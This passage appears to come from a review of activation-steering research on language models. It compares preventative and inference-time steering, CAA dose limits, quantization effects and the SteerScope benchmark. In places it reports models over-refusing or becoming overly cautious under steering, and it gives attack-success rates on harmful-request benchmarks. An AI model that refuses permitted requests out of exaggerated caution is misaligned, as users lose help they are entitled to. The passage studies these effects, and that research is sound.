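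Before training, the model answered about 6% of the questions about the new facts correctly, presumably by inference from earlier events. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 93% but also increased hallucination. Both steering methods could return the hallucination score to its original level of about 20. Inference-time steering did so at a coefficient of 2.0, with accuracy falling to 37%, while preventative steering did so at 1.25, with accuracy at 79%.

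Preventative steering and inference-time steering started from the same data and reached the same hallucination score, which makes this the fairest comparison between them. Preventative steering preserved 84% of the improvement from fine-tuning, compared with 36% for inference-time steering. Inference-time steering also substantially reduced MMLU scores, while preventative steering did not reduce them.

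With preventative steering, the model got 21% of the facts it was supposed to learn wrong, up from 7%, so the researchers understate the side effects when they call them minor. MMLU could not show this loss because it tests knowledge from before this training.

The accuracy figures also don't show why the answers were wrong. The hallucination prompts that Grant and colleagues list tell the model to invent an answer rather than admit uncertainty. Subtracting a vector based on that contrast might make a model decline to state facts it has learned. The 37% would then partly reflect caution, and the model would state those facts again once the steering was turned off. Turning off preventative steering would not restore facts that a model failed to learn under it.

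### Harmless training data

A developer often doesn't know whether a dataset will teach an unwanted trait, so preventative steering also has to be safe on good data. Chen's team tested this in Qwen2.5-7B with two datasets that didn't induce the traits without steering: correct medical answers and answers generated by the model itself.

With steering, the evil score stayed at about zero, while the sycophancy and hallucination scores started somewhat higher and fell to about zero. MMLU scores barely changed. These drops fit the earlier toy model, in which steering on harmless data pushes the model away from the trait. Less hallucination is good if the model still answers what it knows, but the team measured only trait scores and MMLU, so we can't tell whether the model's judgement improved or it became too cautious.

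Grant and colleagues found a more direct sign of overcorrection. After preventative steering on the severe evil data, once the vector was removed, Qwen's activations lay further from the evil direction than the original model's. But the model still scored 33.3 for evil, apparently because it had learned some of the behaviour in a way that the vector didn't block.

### Blocking a harmless lesson

Grant and colleagues also measured how selective preventative steering is. They rewrote the answers in the severe evil data in capital letters and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the result. A selective method would keep the model from learning the evil but let it learn the harmless habit of writing in capitals.

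| Coefficient during training | Evil score | Capital letters in answers | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.2 | 98.5% | 80.3 |
| 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% | 79.1 |
| 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% | 82.6 |
| 3 | 18.4 | 11.5% | 86.8 |
| 9 | 1.4 | 11.0% | 89.3 |

At a coefficient of 1, the model learned nearly all of the capitalization but also much of the evil. At 3, it learned little of either. Coherence rose because a model that learns less from bad data stays closer to the original. Steering that prevented all learning would likewise leave the original MMLU score unchanged. Tests of retained ability therefore need to be paired with a test of what the training was meant to teach. Capitalization is an unusual thing to teach, and here it appeared in the same sentences as the evil content, but the loss of new facts suggests that the problem isn't limited to capitalization.

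On the ordinary versions of the datasets, preventative steering was much less effective against hallucination than against the other two traits. A coefficient of 2 lowered the evil score after training from 91.6 to 32.8 and the sycophancy score from 94.2 to 37.1. For hallucination, a coefficient of 9 lowered the score only from 99.3 to 86.0. Chen's team had eliminated the extra hallucination in their experiment on new facts, but they steered every layer and trained on true statements rather than deliberately invented ones. Grant and colleagues also steered hallucination at layer 20 instead of layer 16, which the original search favoured.

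The effect depended on the vector's direction, since a random vector of the same length left 98% of the evil in place. The evil vector also partly protected against sycophancy, reducing it from 94.1 to 59.2 at a coefficient of 5, whereas the sycophancy vector at the same coefficient only reduced evil from 91.7 to 81.4. The two vectors have similar lengths, so a difference in steering strength can't explain the asymmetry.

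Llama-3.1-8B needed larger coefficients and lost more coherence. Preventative steering with a coefficient of 6 reduced evil from 90.9 to 55.8 and coherence from 90.6 to 85.7. A coefficient of 9 reduced evil to 23.1 and coherence to 78.6. Grant and colleagues steered layer 23, which is at the same relative depth as Qwen's layer 20, although Chen's team had found layer 16 most effective in Llama. Steering a better layer might have reduced evil as much with less loss of coherence.

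The automated recipe also failed on another small model, Qwen3-4B. The judge rated none of the 1,000 responses it gave under the evil system prompts as evil. Nearly all were refusals, so the vector separated refusals from ordinary answers and gave no protection. Grant and colleagues instead extracted a vector by running evil text from Qwen2.5-14B through Qwen3-4B. This vector reduced the evil score from 90.4 to 42.2.

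The scores also depend on how the models are tested. When Grant and colleagues changed the system prompt between training and evaluation, the evil score that remained after preventative steering in Qwen2.5-7B fell from 33.3 to 4.8. Part of what looks like a property of the weights therefore depends on the wording of the prompt. The choice of judge also affects the scores, especially for coherence. GPT-4.1-mini scored 3.8% of the responses in the evil experiments below 50 for coherence, while Llama-3.3-70B scored 9.1% of them below 50.

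### Refusing harmful requests

In their audit, Tang and colleagues tested whether preventative steering changes a model's willingness to help with harmful requests. They trained the two original models and Qwen2.5-14B on sycophancy or hallucination data, varying the steering coefficient from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.25. Their main safety measure was attack success on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Attack success is the share of requests that obtain harmful help.

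Steering did little damage by the usual measures. Coherence stayed flat or rose slightly in every sweep, and the choice of training data affected Llama's MMLU score more than steering did. Trait scores before steering ranged from 89 to 100 across the six combinations of model and trait.

| Model and trait | Trait score at coefficient 3 | Attack success at 0 | Attack success at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
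| Qwen2.5-7B, sycophancy | 59.8 | 20% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy | 27.9 | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, sycophancy | 76.4 | 48% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hallucination | 77.3 | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hallucination | 94.6 | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, hallucination | 70.0 | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Hallucination steering changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination. Most of the safety improvement had appeared by a coefficient of 1.25, at which point the hallucination score was still above 96 in every model. The larger Qwen model followed the same pattern as the smaller one, with a bigger drop in attack success.

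The improvement could be spillover from the hallucination vector, or preventative steering may have stopped some of the damage that training on hallucination data does to refusals. That damage seems to have been severe. Without steering, attack success in Qwen2.5-7B was 72.3% after hallucination training, compared with 20% after sycophancy training. Tang and colleagues raise the second possibility, but they measured attack success only in fine-tuned models. Without a figure for the original models, it's unclear whether 4.4% is a return to normal or a new tendency to refuse.

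A model that refuses everything would also have a very low attack success rate. XSTest, another benchmark in the audit, was designed to detect exaggerated caution, but Tang and colleagues used only its unsafe prompts. The Qwen models improved less on these prompts than on HarmBench. Even with strong hallucination steering, Qwen2.5-7B complied with roughly 25–30% of the requests and Qwen2.5-14B with 37–43%.

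For sycophancy, the safety benchmarks gave different results. In Llama, attack success on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance on XSTest fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. In Qwen2.5-14B, attack success ended where it started, but compliance on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. That increase is large enough to worry about, and testing on HarmBench alone would have missed it.

Each result comes from a single training run, and the audit gives no confidence intervals. Chance is unlikely to explain the large falls in attack success, because they appear in all three models. The 3.7-point rise in Llama lacks this support across models, so it could be due to chance. It is also unclear how to interpret attack success in Llama under hallucination steering, which fell to 14.5% at a coefficient of 2.25 and then rose again to 22.0%.

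The choice of layers for Qwen2.5-14B is another weak point. Tang and colleagues scaled up the layer choices from the 28-layer model, which gave layers 34 and 27 of 48, instead of searching for the best ones. The high sycophancy score of 76.4 might therefore be due to a poor layer rather than to the larger model being harder to steer.

Even the 7B results vary between studies. Tang and colleagues reduced sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B only to 59.8 with a coefficient of 3, while Grant and colleagues, steering at nominally the same layer, reduced it to 37.1 with a coefficient of 2. Differences in training or evaluation prompts could explain the gap, which is larger than many of the effects discussed here.

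The audit also can't show which method suppresses traits with fewer side effects. Tang and colleagues applied inference-time steering to the original models, which had trait scores between 4 and 34. They applied preventative steering during training that would otherwise have produced scores of 89 or more. The two sweeps never reached comparable trait levels, and only the preventative steering sweep included measurements of MMLU and refusals.

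Inference-time steering looked good on the reported measures, bringing trait scores below 6 with coherence above 89 in every case except hallucination in Llama, where coherence fell to 40 at a coefficient of 3. But removing a slight tendency from an ordinary model is easier than undoing training that has made the trait almost universal.

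## Dose sweeps with a fixed limit on benchmark losses

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced contrastive activation addition (CAA) in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* and reported that coefficients of 1 and −1 had no significant effect on MMLU. They cut each question down to two options and averaged the probability that Llama-2-13B-Chat gave to the right one, so guessing would score 0.5. The unsteered model scored 0.63, and the steered scores for seven behaviours ranged from 0.57 to 0.65, with the lowest from steering away from hallucination. A fall from 0.63 to 0.57 removes almost half of the model's margin over guessing, although the model may have become less confident without getting more answers wrong.

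Two coefficients can't show how the loss grows with the dose. Raj first set a limit on the acceptable loss, then looked for the strongest steering within it.

### Choosing a coefficient under a limit

The four models were Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. The behaviours were sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, a preference for immediate reward, and willingness to coordinate with other AIs. Each question offered two answers, and the behaviour score was the average probability the model gave to the answer that showed the behaviour.

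Raj split each behaviour's questions into three sets. For sycophancy, he used 900 questions to build the vectors, 300 to choose the settings and 300 for the final test. Corrigibility had the fewest questions, split into 204, 68 and 68. He built a vector for each of the seven behaviours at every layer and scaled the vectors within a layer to the same length, so that a given coefficient meant the same dose for each behaviour.

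He then chose the layer based on behaviour alone. He tried every layer at coefficients of 1 and −1, then tested the nine layers around the best one at coefficients from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5. He picked the layer with the largest combined effect in both directions. This layer was usually a little before the middle of the network in the Llama and Mistral models, and about two-thirds of the way through in Qwen.

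Only then did he measure capability, using MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage). A coefficient α was acceptable if

$$\min_k L_k(\alpha)\ge-\varepsilon$$

Here $L_k(\alpha)$ is the lower 95% confidence bound on the change in accuracy on benchmark $k$, and ε is the limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj estimated the bound by resampling the questions 10,000 times. He chose the acceptable coefficient with the largest behavioural effect, or 0 if none was both acceptable and useful.

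These invented numbers show how the rule works, with all figures in percentage points:

| Coefficient | Gain in behaviour | Lower bound, MMLU | Lower bound, ARC | Lower bound, HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −0.6 |
| 1 | 9 | −1.6 | −2.2 | −0.8 |
| 1.5 | 13 | −3.1 | −4.0 | −1.9 |
| 2 | 15 | −5.8 | −6.5 | −3.2 |

The benchmark with the worst result determines the choice of steering coefficient. With a limit of 1 point, the choice is no steering, because even a coefficient of 0.5 has a bound of −1.2. With a limit of 3 points the choice is 1, and with 5 points it is 1.5. The measured loss at a coefficient of 1 might be only half a point, but this coefficient fails the 1-point limit because the data are consistent with a loss of 2.2 points.

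Finally, Raj fixed each layer and coefficient and retested them on new questions. A setting passed if its behavioural effect was still statistically clear and the losses on all three benchmarks were again within the limit. He did not pick another setting when one failed.

The procedure does not search for a layer that gives nearly the same effect with smaller benchmark losses. Searching over layers and coefficients together might find more usable settings, so the survival rates may understate what CAA could achieve.

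### Survival on new questions

Four models, seven behaviours and two directions make 56 cases at each limit.

| Limit | Cases with nonzero steering | Cases that survived | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

At the 1-point limit, the rule chose no steering in the other 32 cases. Nine of 56 survived (16%), so anyone who accepts a loss of at most one point will usually end up with nothing.

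The behavioural effects were stable. Across the 109 distinct settings, the average gain was 0.125 on the questions used for selection and 0.124 on the new ones. At the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 settings kept a clear behavioural effect, but only 9 stayed within the benchmark limit again.

The models differed too. At 1 point, Mistral kept four of its five settings and Llama 2 none of its three. At 3 points the order changed, and Mistral had the lowest survival, with 8 of 14, while Qwen had the highest, with 12 of 14. With so few cases per model, I would not rank the models on this. (The 5-point limit added only three survivors.)

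### How much of the failure is statistical

A setting can fail the 1-point limit without doing any damage. Suppose that steering changes whether the model is right on 5% of questions, with as many gains as losses, so the true loss is zero. With 1,500 questions, the standard error of the measured change is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05}{1500}}\approx0.0058$$

or 0.58 percentage points. If the bound is the lower end of an ordinary 95% interval, it lies about 1.1 points below the measured change. The steered model would then have to do slightly better than the unsteered one to pass.

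That would happen about 41% of the time on a benchmark of 1,500 questions. Raj's held-out sets had 1,500 questions each for MMLU and HellaSwag, and 1,172 for ARC. If the three results were independent, this harmless steering would pass all three only about 6% of the time. With a limit of 3 points, it would pass about 99% of the time.

The pass rate depends heavily on how many benchmark answers steering changes. If steering changed 1% of answers instead of 5%, it would pass the 1-point limit about 88% of the time. Much of the increase in survival when the limit rises from 1 to 3 points could come from sample size, and Raj acknowledges that the low figure may partly reflect conservative bounds.

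Selection also makes a coefficient more likely to fail the retest. Some coefficients met the limit the first time because the sample of questions happened to suit them, and they may exceed it on new questions. The rule also selects the strongest coefficient that meets the limit, and the benchmark loss at that coefficient will often be close to the limit.

The 3-point results are therefore more useful. Eleven of the 55 settings failed the benchmarks on retesting. Harmless steering would seldom fail at this limit, so some of those 11 probably caused real losses, though not necessarily of a full 3 points.

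### Losses on tests outside the limit

Raj's average losses on Wikipedia perplexity (6.63%) and GSM8K (10.24 points) come from the settings chosen under the 3-point limit. Neither test was used to choose those settings.

The rise in perplexity tracked the relative dose closely, with a rank correlation of 0.819 between the dose and the increase in log perplexity. There is a theoretical reason to expect a link. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved for a simplified model that a small coefficient raises cross-entropy by approximately

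$$\Delta\text{CE}(\alpha)\approx c\,\alpha^2$$

where $c$ is never negative and depends on the vector and the text. Training has already brought the model to a minimum of its loss, so a small push in either direction makes predictions worse, slowly at first and then faster. The proof assumes a perfectly trained model with very simple data. But Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the same U-shaped curve around zero in eleven real models, on a million tokens of web text, for concepts that included evil. It also agrees with what Izawa and colleagues saw in Qwen, where adding and subtracting a trait worsened perplexity about equally.

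Because the formula squares the coefficient, doubling the coefficient quadruples the predicted increase in cross-entropy. A 6.63% rise in perplexity is a rise of about 0.064 in cross-entropy, so if the formula still held at twice the coefficient, cross-entropy would rise by about 0.26 and perplexity by about 29%. Raj's rank correlation can't confirm the square, because any steadily rising curve would give the same correlation. The formula also fails at large doses, where the loss levels off because the output no longer depends on the prompt.

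The GSM8K result is more worrying and less certain. In 42 of the 56 cases there was no statistically clear loss, but with only 64 problems, that is weak evidence that steering did no harm. If steering changed the result on a fifth of the problems, the 95% interval would extend about 11 points either way, so a true loss of 10 points would often go undetected.

The average loss is better supported than the individual losses, but less well than an average from 56 separate experiments would be, because every case used the same 64 problems and all 14 cases for a model shared one unsteered baseline. If a model's baseline was 5 points too high by luck, all 14 of its losses would be 5 points too large.

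The average also doesn't describe a typical case. In Llama 3.1, the ordinary correlation between dose and GSM8K loss was 0.820, but the rank correlation was only 0.491. This gap suggests a few strongly steered settings account for much of the loss, so mild steering might lower scores by much less than 10 points.

Some of the apparent loss of reasoning could also come from changes in answer formatting. *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates activations instead of adding a vector, found that scores on a small version of GSM8K varied with formatting, even though the model often generated the correct answer. Raj scored answers flexibly, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

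### Control vectors and spillover

Raj tested whether any sufficiently large disturbance would shift the behaviour scores. He compared each of the 109 settings with 20 random vectors of the same length and 20 vectors built from the real data with the positive and negative labels shuffled. He also scaled random vectors until they disturbed the model's predictions on 48 unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did. All three kinds of control had average effects close to zero, compared with 0.124 for the real vectors.

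The matched disturbance is the most convincing of these, because it rules out confusion as the sole reason the model picks the sycophantic answer. The shuffled vectors were a tougher comparison in Llama 3.1, where the real vector beat nearly all of its shuffled versions in only 53% of settings. A shuffled average can keep some of the true direction by chance, and scaling it up to full length magnifies that part.

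These comparisons measure only behaviour, so they don't show whether a random vector of the same length would have lowered GSM8K scores as much. We therefore can't tell whether the loss comes from the trait or from the length of the steering vector.

Raj also tested whether the angle between two vectors predicts spillover. He steered each behaviour while measuring the other six, at seven depths in each model, which gave 1,176 measurements. The rank correlation between the cosine of that angle and the spillover was 0.290. It was positive in all four models and very unlikely to be due to chance.

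Cosine similarity gives only a hint of whether steering one behaviour will raise or lower another, and almost no indication of how much. When Raj ignored signs and compared only sizes, the correlation was 0.042.

Depth mattered more, with average spillover peaking at 0.036 about 42% of the way through the network and ranging from 0.006 to 0.016 at the other depths. In the Llama and Mistral models, Raj's procedure also selected the 42% depth most often, because steering there had the largest effect on the target. At least in those models, the best depth for steering one behaviour may be among the worst for avoiding changes in others.

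### New subjects and free text

The sycophancy questions covered opinions about natural language processing research and politics. Raj built a vector from each subject and tested it on the other, using the layer and coefficient he had already chosen. The effect was in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases and statistically significant in 9.

He reports that the vectors kept a median of 46.5% of their effect on the new subject, counting only the nine cases that had clearly worked on the original one. The results varied so widely that halving the expected effect would be a poor correction for any particular model. In Llama 3.1, steering away from sycophancy with the research vector lowered the score by 0.264 on research questions and by 0.070 on political ones, so about a quarter of the effect carried over. In Qwen, the same kind of vector worked more than twice as well on political questions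 as on research questions. In Mistral, it made the model slightly more sycophantic about politics.

Raj also ran a harder test using free text, giving each model 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol rated the answers from 0 to 4 without being told which had been steered.

| Behaviour | Steered away from it | Unsteered | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
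| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Only sycophancy kept its order. Steering towards refusal did not increase refusals, and steering away from hallucination, if anything, slightly increased it. A developer who had checked the hallucination vector on two-option questions would have expected a decrease.

CAA does not always fail this way. When Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate free text from Llama 2 7B, the hallucination score was 2.60 when they subtracted the vector, 3.28 without steering and 3.84 when they added it. Refusal barely changed in either direction. They adapted their prompts from the same kind of multiple-choice questions they had used to produce the vectors, which may have made the test easier.

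Persona vectors, which come from whole responses, could do better, but Raj didn't test them. His results show that when a model has to write instead of answering multiple-choice questions, a behavioural effect can disappear and benchmark losses can grow.

### Why MMLU can stay flat

In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) accidentally found a weakness in MMLU as a measure of steering damage. They were testing whether steering harms capabilities more in quantized models, whose weights are stored with fewer bits to save memory. They compared 8-bit and 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B with the ordinary 16-bit versions.

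Bhandari and Wade originally planned to use MMLU, but accuracy stayed flat over the whole range of coefficients, even strong ones. They had added the vector only at the last token, so an MMLU question scored from the probabilities of the answer letters received it once. A 300-token written solution receives it about 300 times, because each new token becomes the last one in turn. When Bhandari and Wade steered every position instead, MMLU accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.36, not far above the 0.25 expected from guessing.

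They replaced MMLU with 200 GSM8K problems, for which the model had to write out its reasoning. They also stopped comparing equal coefficients and compared equal effects. For each model they found the coefficient α* that produced half of the largest behavioural change, or 40% or 30% if half was too costly, and calculated

$$\text{cost}=\text{accuracy}(0)-\text{accuracy}(\alpha^*)$$

The comparison is fairer because a quantized model might simply need a larger coefficient to reach the same result.

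Steering towards a positive or negative tone lowered the 16-bit models' GSM8K accuracy by 2 to 5 points. That is well below Raj's average loss of 10.24 points, but the method guaranteed a low figure because Bhandari and Wade accepted an effect level only if the 16-bit model lost less than 10 points at that level. Tone is also a different target from sycophancy or hallucination, and half of the maximum effect may be a weaker dose than Raj's.

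Quantization made little difference to how much steering lowered benchmark scores. Across three models, the 8-bit versions lost 1.0 point less than the 16-bit versions, with a 90% interval from 2.6 points less to 0.7 more. The 4-bit versions lost an estimated 1.7 points less, but the interval ran from 6.7 less to 3.3 more, so they could still lose meaningfully more than the 16-bit versions. The steering vectors also barely changed direction, with cosine similarities of at least 0.945 between the 4-bit and 16-bit versions.

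The benchmark loss from steering has to be reported beside the unsteered score, as Mistral's results show. Without steering, Mistral's GSM8K accuracy was 54.5% with 16-bit weights and 36.5% with 4-bit weights, while the other models lost between 2 and 5 points from the same change. Steering then seemed to lower accuracy by 8 points less in the 4-bit Mistral than in the 16-bit version, partly because the 4-bit model had less accuracy to lose.

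Scoring errors also affected the results. The program that read the GSM8K answers had missed correct ones that ended in a bare number, and fixing it changed 1,644 answers from wrong to right. Before the fix, one Llama run had looked too damaged to use.

### Sudden failure

Bhandari and Wade also steered the length of the model's reasoning, measured in tokens. Steering toward longer reasoning worked gradually at first. In Qwen, the median answer grew from 203 to 258 tokens as the coefficient rose to 40. Beyond some point, answers ran on until they hit the 2,048-token cap. Steering toward shorter reasoning cut length by only 12–30%, depending on the model, before the output collapsed to nothing.

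The models seem to tolerate very different coefficients. Bhandari and Wade scaled their vectors to length 1, so dividing each coefficient by the average length of the residual stream gives the relative dose.

| Model | Largest tested coefficient with few failures in both directions | Length of residual stream | Relative dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40 | 267.1 | 0.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | 10.4 | 0.38 |
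| Gemma-2-9B | 200 | 403.3 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 9.4 | 0.64 |

Expressing the coefficients as relative doses reduces the difference from a factor of 50 to a factor of about four, but a relative dose that is safe in Llama could still ruin Qwen's output.

Collapse can also make the estimated capability loss far too high. The original procedure selected operating points by the largest change in answer length, and an empty answer is a very large change. It therefore selected operating points on the edge of collapse, where the average GSM8K loss was 53 points, compared with 8 points where few outputs had failed. Bhandari and Wade corrected this by excluding coefficients at which more than 10% of answers failed. Relying on an MMLU score can cause the opposite error and make the loss look far too low.

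### Claims that rest on MMLU

MMLU questions can reveal capability losses from steering. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) had models write out their reasoning before answering 171 MMLU questions. They steered the models with Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that adjusts features found by a sparse autoencoder. Across 14 styles and traits, accuracy fell from 64.1% to 46.3% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 85.5% to 73.4% in Llama 3.3 70B.

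Part of that loss may again come from formatting, because Sprejer and colleagues marked an answer wrong if the model left out the required tag. They report that missing tags usually went with incoherent responses, so most of the loss was probably real. The loss also varied by trait. In the 8B model, steering towards concise answers left accuracy at 60.8%, while steering towards humour cut it to 32.2%. They tested only the strength that Auto Steer chose, so a weaker setting might have lowered accuracy less.

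Steering can also lower MMLU scores when the model answers without written reasoning, if the vector acts on enough of the text. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* steered Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty at every token. One method lowered the MMLU score by 16 points, while another stayed within about 3 points of the unsteered model.

Raj's own benchmarks may show the same effect. He applied the steering vector from the start of the answer, so it probably affected very few token positions on an MMLU question, whereas a HellaSwag ending runs over many tokens. HellaSwag often set the limit in Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen, although MMLU was prominent among the limiting benchmarks in Llama 3.1. A limit based on MMLU alone would presumably have allowed stronger steering in the first three models.

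This makes earlier results less reassuring. Panickssery and colleagues added their vectors only after the user's prompt, so their small MMLU changes are weak evidence about a model steered through a long answer. The same mechanism could explain why Izawa and colleagues found stable MMLU scores at strengths where the text had become incoherent. A fall in MMLU, like the one Chen's team saw with inference-time steering, is still good evidence of damage, but a flat score is good evidence of safety only if the vector acted throughout the question or the model had to write out its reasoning.

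One benchmark is not enough to measure the side effects of steering. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods and found that their ranking depended on which side effect was measured. MMLU scores after preventative steering avoid the single-token problem, because the altered weights act on every token, but they still cover only the abilities that MMLU tests.

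## Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning on shared benchmarks

A developer who wants a more cheerful or less sycophantic model can ask for one in the system prompt. Prompting doesn't require access to activations, so it also works on models available only through an API. Steering is worth the extra effort only if it does something a prompt can't, or does the same thing with less damage to the model's capabilities.

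Studies of a single method rarely show how steering compares with prompting and fine-tuning, because each study uses its own prompts, judge and layer. Tang's and Grant's groups, for example, got very different results from preventative steering against sycophancy in the same Qwen model. A comparative benchmark keeps the models, prompts and judges the same and changes only the method.

*AxBench* (2025) compared steering, prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts and found that even simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes that ranking and argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform the baselines. Apart from the intended effect, AxBench measured only instruction following and fluency, so a method could rank well even if it ruined the model's arithmetic.

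Yang and colleagues built a broader benchmark, SteerScope, to detect more of the damage. They used it to compare 19 steering methods with two kinds of prompt and two kinds of fine-tuning in the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. For each of 500 concepts, the model DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 72 pairs of responses to the same instructions, one expressing the concept and one avoiding it. The benchmark has 15 measures: one for the intended effect, eleven for side effects, one for how well the effect holds in other languages, and two for how much a method depends on its training examples.

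### How SteerScope scores a method

A judge, GPT-4o-mini, rates each response from 0 to 2 on how clearly it expresses the concept ($C$), how relevant it is to the instruction ($I$) and how fluent it is ($F$). SteerScope takes over AxBench's way of combining the three, the harmonic mean:

$$O=\frac{3}{\frac{1}{C}+\frac{1}{I}+\frac{1}{F}}$$

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 3/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5, below the ordinary average of 1.67. If any rating is 0, the whole score is 0, as when a fluent response expresses the concept but ignores the question.

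Yang and colleagues calculate the overall score for each response before averaging. Suppose half of a method's responses don't address the question and the other half leave out the concept. Its average ratings for concept and relevance could both be 1, but its overall score would be 0.

The judge's ratings are noisy. In AxBench, five people rated steered responses, and their ratings correlated at only 0.57 with each other and 0.58 with the judge's. Averaging over thousands of responses removes much of the noise, but it doesn't remove any bias in the judge.

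The overall score covers only three ratings, so Yang and colleagues also calculate a composite of side effects. They take the drop on each of the eleven side-effect measures relative to the unsteered model, divide it by the length of that measure's scale, and average:

$$S=\frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11}\frac{m_j(0)-m_j(\alpha)}{s_j}$$

Here $m_j(0)$ and $m_j(\alpha)$ are the scores on measure $j$ without and with steering, and $s_j$ is 2 for the judge's ratings and 1 for the other measures. The sign flips for measures where a lower score is better. The eleven measures are relevance, fluency, MMLU, TruthfulQA, language understanding, mathematics, IFEval, compliance with harmful requests, refusal of harmless ones, and two measures of social bias.

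A composite of 0.10 means an average loss of ten percentage points. It doesn't show which measures got worse. A method that lost 55 points on mathematics and nothing elsewhere would score 0.05, the same as one that lost 5 points on every measure. Gains on one measure also cancel losses on another.

Five of the eleven measures use the probabilities of candidate answers, and the judge receives at most 128 tokens of each response. Damage that builds up over a long answer would show mainly in the mathematics and IFEval scores, so the composite score may understate the damage from steering.

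### Prompting against difference-of-means steering

Yang and colleagues' main baseline is prompting. They had DeepSeek write a short instruction for each concept and put it before the user's question. On both models, any steering method that expressed the concepts more strongly than this prompt also had a higher composite score for side effects.

One of the best steering methods was the all-layer version of the prompt-imitating method from *Steer Like the LLM*. At its chosen strength, it raised concept expression by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger, with composite scores of 0.11 and 0.12. It beat the tailored prompt on AxBench's overall score and lost its lead only when the comparison included the wider set of side effects.

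Persona vectors use difference-of-means steering, a simpler approach that needs no further training. The table compares difference-of-means steering with four other approaches in the 2B model, on 50 concepts. Each figure is the change from the unsteered model on the 0–2 scale. The other languages are Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other languages | Relevance loss, English | Relevance loss, other languages | Fluency loss, English | Fluency loss, other languages |
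|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored prompt | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Fixed prompt | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Prompt-imitating steering, all layers | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Difference-of-means steering | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

In English, difference-of-means steering had a third of the tailored prompt's effect, but it reduced relevance more than twice as much and fluency about 19 times as much. The steering effect was about as strong in other languages, but the losses of relevance and fluency more than doubled, so testing only in English would have missed most of the damage.

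Steering degraded the 9B model's output less. In English, difference-of-means steering raised the concept rating by 0.46 and lowered relevance by 0.38 and fluency by 0.14, while the tailored prompt raised the concept rating by 1.08 and lowered relevance and fluency by 0.04 each. In other languages, steering lowered fluency by 0.20. Steering was still clearly worse than prompting on all three ratings.

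Fine-tuning did not beat the tailored prompt either. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute and trains a small add-on to the weights, had a slightly stronger effect than the prompt in the 2B model but lost nearly three times as much relevance. In the 9B model, its effect was weaker and its losses were larger. Ordinary fine-tuning took so much compute that Yang and colleagues tried it on only 20 concepts, too few for a close comparison.

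The benchmark also includes a control vector, computed by shuffling the labels before subtracting the means. In the 2B model, it reduced relevance by only 0.01 and fluency by less than 0.01. This result may not settle whether a random push does as much damage as a real steering vector, a question Raj's experiments left open. The difference between the means of two randomly mixed groups is normally a very short vector, so unless it was lengthened to match the real one, the control push was much weaker.

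### Does the result apply to character traits?

The 500 concepts come from labels for features that a sparse autoencoder found in Gemma. Most are topics or styles, and Yang and colleagues don't count how many describe character. A model that has to mention an unrelated topic while answering a question about cooking will drift off the question almost by definition, whereas a warm or flattering answer can stay on it. SteerScope may therefore overstate how much a trait vector would lower the relevance rating.

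Prompting may also be less effective for some traits. When Grant and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B to be evil, it almost always refused. A steering vector taken from another model's text might bring out a trait that the model refuses to act out when prompted.

SteerScope's training examples differ from those in the persona-vector recipe too. DeepSeek wrote the responses, so the vectors don't come from text that Gemma produced. SteerScope also reuses AxBench's instructions to include the concept even at the expense of coherence. If the responses with the concept were less coherent than those without it, the mean difference would partly point towards incoherence. This could explain some of the fluency loss, though the tailored prompts also told Gemma to mention the concept even when it seemed out of place.

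The amount of training data also matters. With only 24 training examples per concept, difference-of-means steering improved the 2B model's overall score by an average of 0.027, less than the typical variation of 0.039 between sets of examples. The average gain in the 9B model was 0.209. Persona vectors usually draw on hundreds of responses or more, so they should depend less on which examples are chosen.

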